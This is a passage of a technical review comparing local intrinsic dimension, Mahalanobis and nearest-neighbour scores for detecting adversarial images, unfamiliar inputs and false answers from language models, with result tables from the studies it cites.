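$$\delta\approx 1-\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{1/m}$$

of its distance. For the 100th neighbour, that is 90% of the distance in 2 dimensions, 37% in 10 and only 9% in 50.

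*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2020) showed that the formula gives only a typical value for the shift needed, although Amsaleg and colleagues had stated that any larger shift is certain to work. Furon derived the full distribution around that value. It implies that a shift of exactly the size given by the formula makes the 100th neighbour the nearest little more than a third of the time. The distribution closely matched measurements on six large datasets, four of which had a billion points each.

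This theory is about which inputs are easy to attack, not which ones have been attacked. A clean image in a high-dimensional region may be vulnerable, but flagging it as an attack would be a false alarm. A deep network also isn't a nearest-neighbour classifier, and its vulnerability depends partly on how it was trained. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, describes a study in which attacks succeeded more often on inputs with more coordinates. Training the network to respond less steeply to changes in its input weakened that effect.

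### A detector built from LID at every layer

Ma and colleagues tested LID as a detector on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers). Their method had four steps.

1. They discarded the test images that the trained classifier got wrong and divided the rest into batches of 100.
2. They made two altered copies of each batch, one with an attack and one with random noise of the same size. The noisy copies were meant to stop the detector from flagging every disturbance as an attack.
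3. At every layer, they estimated each image's LID from the distances to its 20 or 30 nearest clean images in the batch. For CIFAR-10 this gave 26 numbers per image.
4. They trained a logistic regression on these numbers to separate attacked images from clean and noisy ones, and then tested it on images they had held back.

So this detector needed labelled examples of attacks. It was a probe whose inputs were LIDs instead of raw hidden states.

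Ma and colleagues compared it with two baselines. One was a kernel density estimate. To compute the other, model uncertainty, they ran the classifier 50 times with random parts switched off and measured how much its predictions varied. They used five attacks. FGM takes a single step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. BIM takes many small steps; version a stops as soon as the classifier is wrong, while version b carries on for 50 steps. JSMA alters a few influential pixels, and Opt searches for the smallest change that works. The AUROCs were:

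| Images | Score | FGM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Density | 0.781 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.688 | 0.952 |
| MNIST | Uncertainty | 0.324 | 0.916 | 0.255 | 0.887 | 0.713 |
| MNIST | Both baselines | 0.824 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.954 |
| MNIST | LID | 0.969 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.922 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | Density | 0.649 | 0.684 | 0.987 | 0.858 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uncertainty | 0.705 | 0.816 | 0.973 | 0.874 | 0.914 |
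| CIFAR-10 | Both baselines | 0.704 | 0.813 | 0.989 | 0.889 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| SVHN | Density | 0.704 | 0.772 | 0.996 | 0.865 | 0.874 |
| SVHN | Uncertainty | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.869 | 0.913 | 0.871 |
| SVHN | Both baselines | 0.869 | 0.836 | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.907 |
| SVHN | LID | 0.976 | 0.876 | 0.997 | 0.951 | 0.976 |

LID had the highest AUROC in all 15 comparisons, though sometimes by very little. On MNIST, the uncertainty detector's AUROCs of 0.324 and 0.255 are worse than guessing because it usually ranked attacked images as safer than the others. Ma and colleagues suggest that BIM-b pushes an image so far past the boundary between classes that the classifier becomes very sure of its wrong answer. LID caught nearly all of these images. Ma and colleagues did not test the maximum softmax probability on its own.

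The detector also worked on attacks it had not seen in training. After training only on FGM attacks against CIFAR-10, it scored 0.933 on Opt and 0.916 on BIM-b. The uncertainty baseline scored 0.913 on Opt but 0.027 on BIM-b.

On CIFAR-10, LID separated attacked images from the others only in the network's late layers, and best at the softmax output. The argument that attacked images leave the manifold of photographs can't fully explain this, because it applies to the pixels themselves. Presumably the network has to magnify the change before LID can detect it using 20 neighbours in a batch of 100.

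### Where the LID detector failed

Ma and colleagues used Opt at its lowest confidence setting, so the attack could stop once the classifier was barely wrong. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, repeated the test on the same networks with settings from 0 to 40. A higher setting makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class. They trained a separate detector for each setting and tested it on attacks at that same setting.

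| Confidence setting | AUROC, MNIST | Attacks detected, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Attacks detected, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.892 | 59% | 0.991 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.860 | 54% | 0.939 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.786 | 37% | 0.832 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.778 | 31% | 0.829 | 43% |
| 40 | 0.819 | 49% | 0.829 | 40% |

At setting 0, the CIFAR-10 result matches that of Ma and colleagues, but the MNIST result is well below their 0.992. Training one detector on all five settings together made detection worse. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC at setting 0 was only 0.842, and it caught 45% of the attacks. It remains unclear why LID misses so many of these attacks. An image deep inside the wrong class may have ordinary-looking neighbours and so an ordinary LID, but BIM-b also pushes images well past the boundary, and LID detected it almost perfectly.

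Lu and colleagues also used images altered to fool one network against another. The detector caught between 26% and 48% of these on MNIST and between 1% and 23% on CIFAR-10. The lowest rates matter less because many of the altered images did not fool the second network. At setting 0 on CIFAR-10, for example, that network classified 96% of the Opt images correctly. But at setting 40 on MNIST, a related attack called EAD fooled the second network about 98% of the time, and the detector caught only 31% of those images.

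The choice of network mattered too. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested LID on CIFAR-10 against the same type of attack as Opt, but with a different network, a 34-layer ResNet. LID scored 0.822, compared with 0.989 in Ma and colleagues' test. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.958 on the ResNet. Across two types of network, three image collections and four attacks, the Mahalanobis detector beat LID in 23 of 24 comparisons.

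Ma and colleagues almost always failed when they tried to evade their own detector, but Lu and colleagues note that researchers studying how to evade such defences had already succeeded against it.

### Density scores for unfamiliar inputs

A softmax only compares the classes with one another. A classifier trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles may be very confident that a picture of a house number is a truck if the picture looks a little like a truck and nothing like the other nine classes. The distance from the picture's hidden state to those of the training data might reveal the mistake.

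Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre. They trained networks on one image collection and tested whether the score could pick out images from another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image instead. Its tests include ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, worked with short requests to a virtual assistant. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that turns text into vectors, to recognise what the user wanted, and then tested it on requests that matched none of the known intents. The AUROCs for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones were:

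| Study | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | $k$-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.899 | 0.991 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.758 | 0.982 | – |
| *Deep Nearest Neighbors* | CIFAR-10 | Five collections, average | 0.909 | 0.865 | 0.946 |
| *Deep Nearest Neighbors* | ImageNet | Four collections, average | 0.820 | 0.555 | 0.844 |
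| Podolskiy and colleagues | CLINC150 (150 intents) | Unsupported requests | 0.971 | 0.984 | – |
| Podolskiy and colleagues | ROSTD (12 intents) | Unsupported requests | 0.993 | 0.998 | – |
| Podolskiy and colleagues | SNIPS (about 75% of the data) | The remaining intents | 0.953 | 0.976 | – |

Part of the gains in Lee and colleagues' study came from tuning. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.939. Combining several layers and slightly adjusting each test image to bring it closer to its class raised the score to 0.991. Lee and colleagues chose the settings using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from the same unfamiliar collection they were trying to detect. When they tuned on adversarial images instead, the score for CIFAR-100 against LSUN fell from 0.982 to 0.823. That was still better than the softmax baseline, but the lower figure is more relevant to a developer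 who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect.

The Mahalanobis distance suits data in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Lee and colleagues justify that assumption by showing that if all the clouds have the same covariance, the class probabilities follow a softmax. But a network with a softmax need not have such clouds. *Deep Nearest Neighbors* tested the hidden states of its classifier and found that no class followed a normal distribution. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its Mahalanobis scores varied widely, from 0.986 on the iSUN collection to 0.696 on Places365, a collection of scenes. On ImageNet, the average was close to guessing.

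The nearest-neighbour score does not rely on that assumption, and it beat the softmax baseline on average. On ImageNet, that lead came entirely from images of textures, where it scored 0.974 against 0.796 for softmax. Softmax did better on the other three collections, by 0.877 to 0.859, 0.809 to 0.801 and 0.798 to 0.741. Energy, another score computed from the classifier's outputs, had a higher average than both on this harder task, at 0.862.

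The neighbour-distance result improved to an average of 0.909 on ImageNet when the network's training explicitly pulled images of the same class together. Scaling the vectors to length 1 was essential. Familiar images tend to have longer vectors, which puts them farther apart, so without scaling the detector missed nearly all the unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

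### The result on text

Podolskiy and colleagues' study is the closest of these to language models. Its AUROC gains were small because the softmax baseline was already strong, but they were useful in practice. On CLINC150, at a threshold that caught 95% of the unsupported requests, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly rejected 6.8% of the valid ones, compared with 11.6% for softmax.

They attribute this to how fine-tuning arranged the hidden states. On CLINC150, the average cosine similarity between a request and the centre of its class was 0.96 (1 means the same direction), while the average between the centres of different classes was about 0. A CNN, an older type of network, separated the classes less cleanly, which made the distance less useful. On SNIPS, the CNN's Mahalanobis score was 0.871, lower than its softmax score of 0.937.

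Even with RoBERTa, detection was difficult for requests close in meaning to a known intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" as familiar. *Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model* (2024), a literature review, concludes that the Mahalanobis distance still has some advantage on such tasks, but not a large one.

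### What may not carry over to text generation

All these classifiers had fixed classes, which made failure easy to define. A photo of a house number has no correct label among ten kinds of animal and vehicle, so every unfamiliar image the detector let through led to an error. But a language model can answer an unusual question correctly and get a familiar one wrong.

The best density results relied on clusters created by training with class labels. It is not obvious why training a model to predict the next token would separate true answers from false ones. Labels are not strictly necessary, since *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) reports good results from Mahalanobis distances with unlabelled text from a single domain. But that method detects text from outside the domain, and a false answer about medicine is still within the medical domain.

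Attacks on images make small, continuous changes, such as shifting a pixel by a thousandth. Each altered image therefore stays close to a clean original, and Ma and colleagues trained their detector on such pairs. Text changes one whole token at a time, and a jailbreak may be an entirely new passage that reads like normal prose. Hallucinations usually involve no attacker. The model generates the false answer from tokens to which it assigns high probability, so the argument that LID should be high because an attack pushes the input off the manifold does not apply.

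## Do false answers have a higher local intrinsic dimension?

In 2024, Yin and colleagues reported that false answers from Meta's Llama-2 models had a higher local intrinsic dimension (LID) than true ones, and that LID distinguished false answers from true ones better than semantic entropy did. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that the method did little better than guessing on newer models. The two tests differed in the models used, how answers were labelled and where the answers ended. The choice of layer may also have mattered.

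### The original test

Yin and colleagues tested the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The models had to answer the TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions from memory, while the prompts for CoQA and TydiQA included a passage containing the answer. The researchers treated a high LID as a sign of a false answer. As described earlier, they measured LID at the last token, in the layer just after the one with the highest total LID, using the 500 nearest neighbours and the GeoMLE correction.

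This requires no labels, and the neighbours include both true and false answers. To compute the AUROC, they counted an answer as true if its wording overlapped enough with the dataset's reference answer.

| Questions | LID, 7B | Semantic entropy, 7B | LID, 13B | Semantic entropy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.767 | 0.690 | 0.772 | 0.758 |
| TydiQA | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.759 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.775 | 0.736 |
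| HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.749 | 0.708 |
| **Average of the four** | **0.746** | **0.694** | **0.764** | **0.736** |
| TriviaQA, five worked examples in the prompt | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.786 |
| HotpotQA, five worked examples in the prompt | 0.729 | 0.728 | 0.769 | 0.781 |

LID scored higher on all four sets and needs only one answer per question, whereas semantic entropy used ten. But with five worked examples in the prompt, LID's lead shrank to 0.010 or less, and in one case semantic entropy scored higher.

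The probe in this comparison was weak. Yin and colleagues trained SAPLMA on 3,000 labelled answers per dataset, and it averaged 0.614 on the smaller model and 0.618 on the larger one. The same kind of probe scored 0.810 in Li and colleagues' benchmark. So the test shows that LID can beat several confidence baselines, but gives little evidence about how it compares with a good probe.

### Does mixing human and model text raise the LID?

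Yin and colleagues expected false answers to have a high LID because they combine a human prompt with text that the model made up. To test this, they gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it write the rest. Asked who played the title role in the Flint films and given "James", for example, the model continued with "Garner" instead of "Coburn". The LIDs at the last token in their five published examples were:

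| Correct answer | LID | Model's own false answer | LID | Half-correct answer | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Coburn | 4.79 | John Cusack | 5.05 | James Garner | 6.98 |
| Dr Josef Venglos | 5.74 | 1970s Celtic manager Jock Stein | 6.87 | Dr Josef Smeda | 7.46 |
| The Popemobile | 6.72 | 007's Aston Martin DB5 | 6.70 | The Black Pearl | 7.86 |
| The Admirable Crichton | 5.41 | Jeeves | 6.43 | The Admirable Bertiel | 7.29 |
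| Zip fastener | 6.47 | The sewing machine | 7.49 | Zip per1 | 9.05 |

The half-correct answer has the highest LID every time, as the hypothesis predicts. But some of these answers are also strings a model would not normally write, such as "Bertiel" and "per1", so their LID may be high because the ending is unusual and not because two authors wrote the text. The ordinary false answers are the ones a detector has to catch, and their LIDs are much closer to those of the correct answers, ranging from 0.02 lower to 1.13 higher.

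Mixing human and model text can't fully explain the difference between true and false answers, because a model's correct answers also follow a human prompt. The hypothesis holds only if the model's correct answers resemble human writing and its false ones don't. The examples above don't test this assumption, because all their correct answers come from the dataset.

### Is the signal local?

LID is meant to describe a small neighbourhood, but Yin and colleagues found that detection kept improving as they counted more answers as neighbours, up to nearly the whole dataset. With that many neighbours, an answer gets a high LID if it is about equally far from all the others, which can happen because it lies far from the rest of the data. The score may then work more like an outlier detector than a measure of dimension.

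Yin and colleagues also took the neighbours from a different dataset than the answers they were testing. The AUROCs were:

| Answers tested | Neighbours from TriviaQA | Neighbours from HotpotQA | Neighbours from TydiQA | Neighbours from CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.765 | 0.747 |
| HotpotQA | 0.729 | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.753 |
| TydiQA | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.751 |
| CoQA | 0.745 | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.763 |

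Where the two datasets match, the figures are the 13B model's results without the GeoMLE correction. Switching datasets lowered the AUROC by at most 0.039 and raised it in three cases, so a developer could reuse one stored set of answers for new tasks. This is also further evidence that the signal isn't very local. CoQA, for example, includes questions about a story in which two children pick flowers for their mother, and the answers to those presumably have few close neighbors among trivia answers.

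Yin and colleagues suggest that neighbours help most when they come from a dataset the model answers more accurately. Two of the three improvements fit this explanation, since the 13B model got 62% of CoQA right, compared with 33% of HotpotQA and 50% of TydiQA. The third doesn't, because TydiQA neighbours improved detection on TriviaQA, where the model got 72% right.

One result suggests a difference at short range. TwoNN, the two-neighbour estimator, gave an intrinsic dimension of 15.45 for a set of false TriviaQA answers and 10.10 for a set of true ones. On CoQA the figures were 17.79 and 16.21. False answers as a group may therefore spread over more directions, but a difference between two groups can be too small, relative to the variation within each, to tell whether a particular answer is false.

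### The same method on newer models

Wang and colleagues tested LID on two models trained to follow instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used five question sets, three of which (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA) also appear in the original study. The test sets had 7,405 to 10,000 questions each. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference answer exactly, and otherwise had a language model judge it. They also trained a small neural-network probe on 9,000 examples from each dataset.

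They ran everything twice. The first time, they used the whole answer, up to a limit of 30 tokens. The second time, they cut each answer off at the end of its first sentence. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama, whole answer | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, whole answer | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
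| Predictive entropy | 0.582 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
| Trained probe | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

(Predictive entropy is length-normalised entropy without the correction for length.) On TriviaQA, LID scored 0.499 for Llama and 0.497 for Mistral on whole answers, which is no better than chance. Yin and colleagues had reported 0.771 and 0.775 on the same dataset. LID did best on PsiLoQA, a set of questions with supporting passages, where it scored 0.599 for Llama and 0.645 for Mistral.

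### Text after the answer

The effect of cutting the answers explains some of the poor results for Llama, but few of those for LID. Llama was prompted to answer "as briefly as possible" but often kept going until it reached the token limit. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, it answered no, wrote that both were American, and then changed its answer to yes. In another case, it named the Ozark Mountains as a radio station's location and then repeated itself until the text broke off mid-sentence. The last token of such an answer reflects whatever the model was writing at the end.

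When only the first sentence of each answer was kept, semantic entropy on Llama rose from near chance to 0.749, the probe rose from 0.725 to 0.875, and LID rose only to 0.584. Mistral usually stopped soon after its first sentence, so there was little trailing text to remove, and LID stayed at about 0.56 either way. Text after the answer therefore can't explain most of the gap between the two studies.

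### Labels that penalise long answers

The labels are a more likely explanation. Yin and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest run of words that appear in the same order in both the answer and the reference, not necessarily side by side. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words in that run and $R$ is the share of the reference's words, the usual score is

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They counted an answer as true if it scored at least 0.5.

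Suppose the reference is a single word and the model's answer has $n$ words, including that one. Then $P=1/n$ and $R=1$, so the score is $2/(n+1)$. This is exactly 0.5 for three words and 0.4 for four, so a correct answer of four or more words would count as a hallucination. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress*, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a full sentence naming the author and the year 1813. The reference was just "1813", so the sentence scores about 0.15. Conversely, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and would pass as true.

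*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much this matters, using the same two models as Wang and colleagues. It scored each detector once against ROUGE-L labels, with a threshold of 0.3, and once against labels from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model acting as a judge. These are the average AUROCs over three question sets, without worked examples:

| Detector | Llama, overlap labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, overlap labels | Mistral, judge labels |
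|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

With overlap labels, counting the words or tokens in an answer beat every other detector in the table. On the NQ-Open question set, answer length scored 0.934 for Mistral. Mistral got only 7.8% of those questions right by the overlap labels, but 39.0% by the judge's. The judge therefore accepted at least a third of the answers that the overlap labels marked as hallucinations, and ROUGE-L had probably rejected many of those because of their length.

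Perplexity fell further than any other detector except answer length, from 0.852 to 0.584 on the same questions. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

To check the judge model, three people rated 200 of Mistral's answers. Of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations, 40% were wrong or refusals, compared with 74% of those the judge marked. Both methods would probably score higher on ordinary answers, because the sample was chosen to include many on which they disagreed.

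Answer length still helped identify false answers when the labels were better. When the prompt included worked examples, the average length of ten sampled answers scored 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral against the judge's labels, not far below semantic entropy at 0.773 and 0.732. False answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. A new detector should therefore have to beat both answer length and the model's confidence.

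*The Illusion of Progress* did not test LID, and the closest measure it tested was effective rank. Both estimate how many directions a set of hidden states spreads over, but effective rank uses the tokens of one answer, while LID uses the neighbours of the answer's last token. Effective rank was strongly correlated with answer length (0.763 for Llama and 0.803 for Mistral), and its AUROC fell by 0.127 and 0.154 when the labels changed. If LID's average AUROC of 0.746 on Llama-2-7B fell as much, it would be about 0.6, close to what Wang and colleagues found. This is a rough guess, because the two measures are quite different and Llama-2 may have written shorter answers.

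### Do other labels rescue the original result?

Yin and colleagues anticipated the objection about labels. On CoQA and TriviaQA, they lowered the ROUGE-L threshold to 0.3, and separately they replaced ROUGE-L with a model that judges whether the reference answer implies the generated one. LID still performed best. For example, on TriviaQA without worked examples, it scored 0.781 with the implication labels, while the best confidence baseline scored 0.758.

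But implication labels can penalise long answers too. The reference "1813" does not imply that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, so an answer that adds this true fact fails the test. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with a person's judgements of 900 answers from three open models. The labelling model was the same size as the one in Yin and colleagues' check, had similar training, and also tested whether the reference implied the answer. At the standard threshold, it marked 468 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinations. So the original result has held up under three labelling rules, but all three tend to count extra information as an error.

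The same study found that ROUGE-L agreed best with human labels at thresholds between 0.03 and 0.07, far below 0.5 or 0.3. Even then, agreement was modest. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.40 and 0.48, compared with 0.81 for two people labelling the same answers.

Judge models also mislabel answers. Valjakka and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrongly marked 117 of Mistral's answers as hallucinations when the prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, but only 32 when it asked whether the answer was factually correct. Kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.63 with the second prompt. Wang and colleagues' labels surely contain errors too, but those errors can't easily explain why LID failed, because predictive entropy reached about 0.76 against the same labels without any training.

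Length may not be the whole explanation, because LID's AUROC rose slightly when Yin and colleagues added worked examples. These examples teach a model to answer in a short, standard format, which should weaken a detector that relies on length. But answer length still scored 0.865 for Mistral with worked examples and overlap labels, so a length effect could have survived in their test too. Yin and colleagues did not compare LID with answer length on the original Llama-2 answers, which would be the simplest way to find out.

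### Layer, neighbourhood and model

The rule for choosing a layer may also have worked badly on the newer models, because intrinsic dimension often peaked very near the output on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA. For LID, Wang and colleagues report a relatively large gap in AUROC between the layer the rule chose and the best layer, so a better rule would have improved the LID results.

It probably wouldn't have helped, though. SQuAD is a set of questions about supplied passages. With its answers cut to the first sentence, the probe got exactly the same AUROC whether Wang and colleagues placed it at the highest peak in intrinsic dimension or at the first effective one, presumably because both rules picked the same layer. The probe scored 0.890 there for Llama and 0.877 for Mistral. LID scored only 0.573 and 0.578, and it was measured at about the same depth if its own peak was in the same place.

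The size of the neighbourhood could be another reason. Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbours, a quarter of their dataset, and a larger share worked better. If Wang and colleagues also used 500 neighbours but drew them from their 7,405 to 10,000 test answers, they used only 5 to 7% of the set. Their neighbourhoods would then have been more local, as the theory of LID requires, but might have worked worse for that reason.

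The newer models may also represent false answers differently. Llama-2 was a plain text predictor in the original test, while both later models had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained on many tasks described in words. Yin and colleagues found that instruction-tuning Llama-2 raised the total LID of its answers, but they didn't report whether it made false answers harder to detect. Testing LID on the untuned version of Llama-3.1 with judge labels would separate the effect of tuning from the effect of using a newer generation of model.

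Beyond these two studies, the closest thing to a replication is in images. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. It finds that flawed images, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers, have a higher LID than correct ones, and proposes that this is because the generator has learned to vary images in ways that real images don't vary. This supports the general idea, but the method derives LID from the generator's training objective instead of from distances to neighbours. The finding also doesn't show that the last token of a false sentence would behave the same way.

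### Why a probe can succeed where LID fails

A trained probe did well on the same hidden states for which LID was near chance, so those states contained information about correctness. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) helps explain this by distinguishing intrinsic dimension, which counts every direction in which the hidden states vary, from discriminative dimension, which counts only the directions needed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, a set of hidden states could vary in 15 directions, only one of which is related to correctness.

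If true answers lay on one flat sheet of points and false answers on a parallel sheet above it, a probe could separate them perfectly by learning which direction is up. But every point would have a local intrinsic dimension (LID) of about 2, provided its neighbours were on its own sheet, so LID couldn't distinguish the two groups. LID can identify false answers only if they vary in more directions locally than true answers do.

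Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Cutting answers to the first sentence hardly changed the intrinsic dimension at the layers they selected, but it made true and false answers easier to separate. For Llama on TriviaQA, the ratio of the variance between the two groups to the variance within them rose from 0.0013 to 0.0185. Both ratios are small because most of the variation in hidden states comes from other things, such as the question's topic.

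### Using intrinsic dimension to choose a layer

Wang and colleagues found a different use for intrinsic dimension. A probe's accuracy depends heavily on the layer it reads, and the best layer varies between models and datasets. Their rule, called FEPoID (first effective peak of intrinsic dimension), selects one without training a probe on each:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension of all the last-token hidden states at every layer with TwoNN.
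2. Go through the peaks from the earliest layer to the latest.
3. Skip a peak if the dimension is higher seven layers later and rises at every step from the layer after the peak up to that point.
4. Train the probe at the first peak that remains.

The average AUROCs for probes at layers chosen in different ways, using whole answers, were:

| How the layer was chosen | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
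|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |

The validation-loss method trains a probe at every layer and keeps the one that fits held-out examples best. On questions, it did almost as well as the first effective peak. With answers cut to the first sentence, the difference was 0.0004 for Llama and 0.0023 for Mistral, and on whole answers from the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, validation loss was slightly ahead. It is also fast, taking about 30 seconds to check all 32 layers of Llama, compared with 10 for the intrinsic dimension. The first effective peak has a clearer advantage when the task is to decide whether a summary is faithful to its source, but only two datasets support that.

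Wang and colleagues argue that the first peak marks the layer where the model has built up the most abstract meaning. To test this, they trained simpler linear probes at the chosen layer of Llama and at the three layers on either side. The chosen layer was the best of the seven on three of the five question sets. The choice hardly mattered on TriviaQA, where all seven layers scored between 0.847 and 0.856, but on PsiLoQA the score fell from 0.885 at the chosen layer to 0.792 at the next. The probe still needs labelled answers, whichever rule picks the layer.

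### Local dimension as a measure of training

Local dimension, averaged over many tokens, can also show how a model's training is going. *Less is More* (2025) measured it in the last layer of several small models. For each test, it sampled up to 60,000 token vectors, applied TwoNN to each vector's 64 or 128 nearest neighbours, and averaged the results.

One experiment examined overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples at the expense of new ones. The model was trained to recognise emotions in dialogue. The average dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after the first pass through the training data, then rose to about 8. The model's error (loss) on new examples rose strongly over the same period. The rise in dimension was visible in the training data alone, so a developer could have noticed it without setting aside labelled examples.

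Another experiment studied grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. A tiny model was trained on a fraction of the possible sums modulo 197. When it learned the rule, the average dimension of the training data began to fall at about the same time as accuracy on new sums began to rise. When trained on only 10% or 15% of the sums, it didn't learn the rule in the time allowed, and the dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat.

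The dimension also depends on what text a model has been trained on. After *Less is More* fine-tuned RoBERTa on a collection of dialogues, the average dimension for new dialogues from that collection fell by 1.19 standard deviations. The average for Reddit comments and Wikipedia text changed by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

In these experiments, a lower dimension generally went with better performance, but Yin and colleagues saw the reverse when they trained Llama-2 on 756 tasks. Total LID rose along with accuracy, and temporary dips in accuracy on TriviaQA coincided with dips in LID. A narrow task may let a model discard information it doesn't need, while varied training may make its representations richer. So even for a whole model, a rise in dimension can accompany better or worse performance, and a developer would have to learn which to expect from each kind of training.

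## Do density and volume scores detect hallucinations?

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) depends only on the ratios between distances. Other scores measure how far an answer lies from known correct ones, how close the model came to choosing a different token, or how much space the answer's hidden states take up. Many of these scores detect hallucinations better than chance. The best distance scores were fitted to labelled examples or combined with the model's probabilities. Volume scores often reflect a text's subject and wording more than its truth.

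| Score | What goes in | What else it needs | Sign of a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level Mahalanobis distance | The hidden state of every token in one answer | Tokens from answers known to be correct | High |
| Contrastive Mahalanobis distance | One vector per answer | Examples of true and false answers | Closer to the false examples |
| NCI and fDBD | The last hidden state at each token | The model's output weights | Low |
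| Hidden score and matrix entropy | The hidden states of all tokens in one text | Nothing | High |
| EigenScore | One vector per sampled answer | Several answers to the same question | High |

### Distance from correct answers

The Mahalanobis distance was good at spotting unfamiliar requests to a virtual assistant, but it did much worse on whole generated answers. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) averaged the hidden states of each answer into one vector and measured that vector's distance from the centre of a training set. On most datasets, this distance was no better than guessing.

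Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). They discard answers one at a time, starting with the most doubtful, and track the average quality of those that remain. A PRR of 0 means the detector's order is no better than random, and 1 means it is ideal.

They got better results by scoring tokens separately:

1. Generate answers to a set of training questions, and keep the tokens of the good answers.
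2. At each layer, compute the centre and covariance of those tokens.
3. For a new answer, measure each token's Mahalanobis distance from the centre and average over the answer. The relative version also subtracts the distance to tokens generated from a general set of prompts.
4. Condense the scores from all layers into ten numbers, and train a linear regression on them to predict answer quality.

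The method therefore uses labels twice, in steps 1 and 4. Keeping only good answers in step 1 raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and on a set of medical questions. So what helps is closeness to the model's good answers, and closeness to its typical output is much less useful. The table gives PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B, using the relative version:

| Questions | Sequence probability | Density | Density and probability | SAPLMA probe | EigenScore |
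|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.522 | 0.619 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.082 | 0.402 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.388 | 0.373 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.112 | 0.023 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.598 | 0.430 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.481 | 0.196 |

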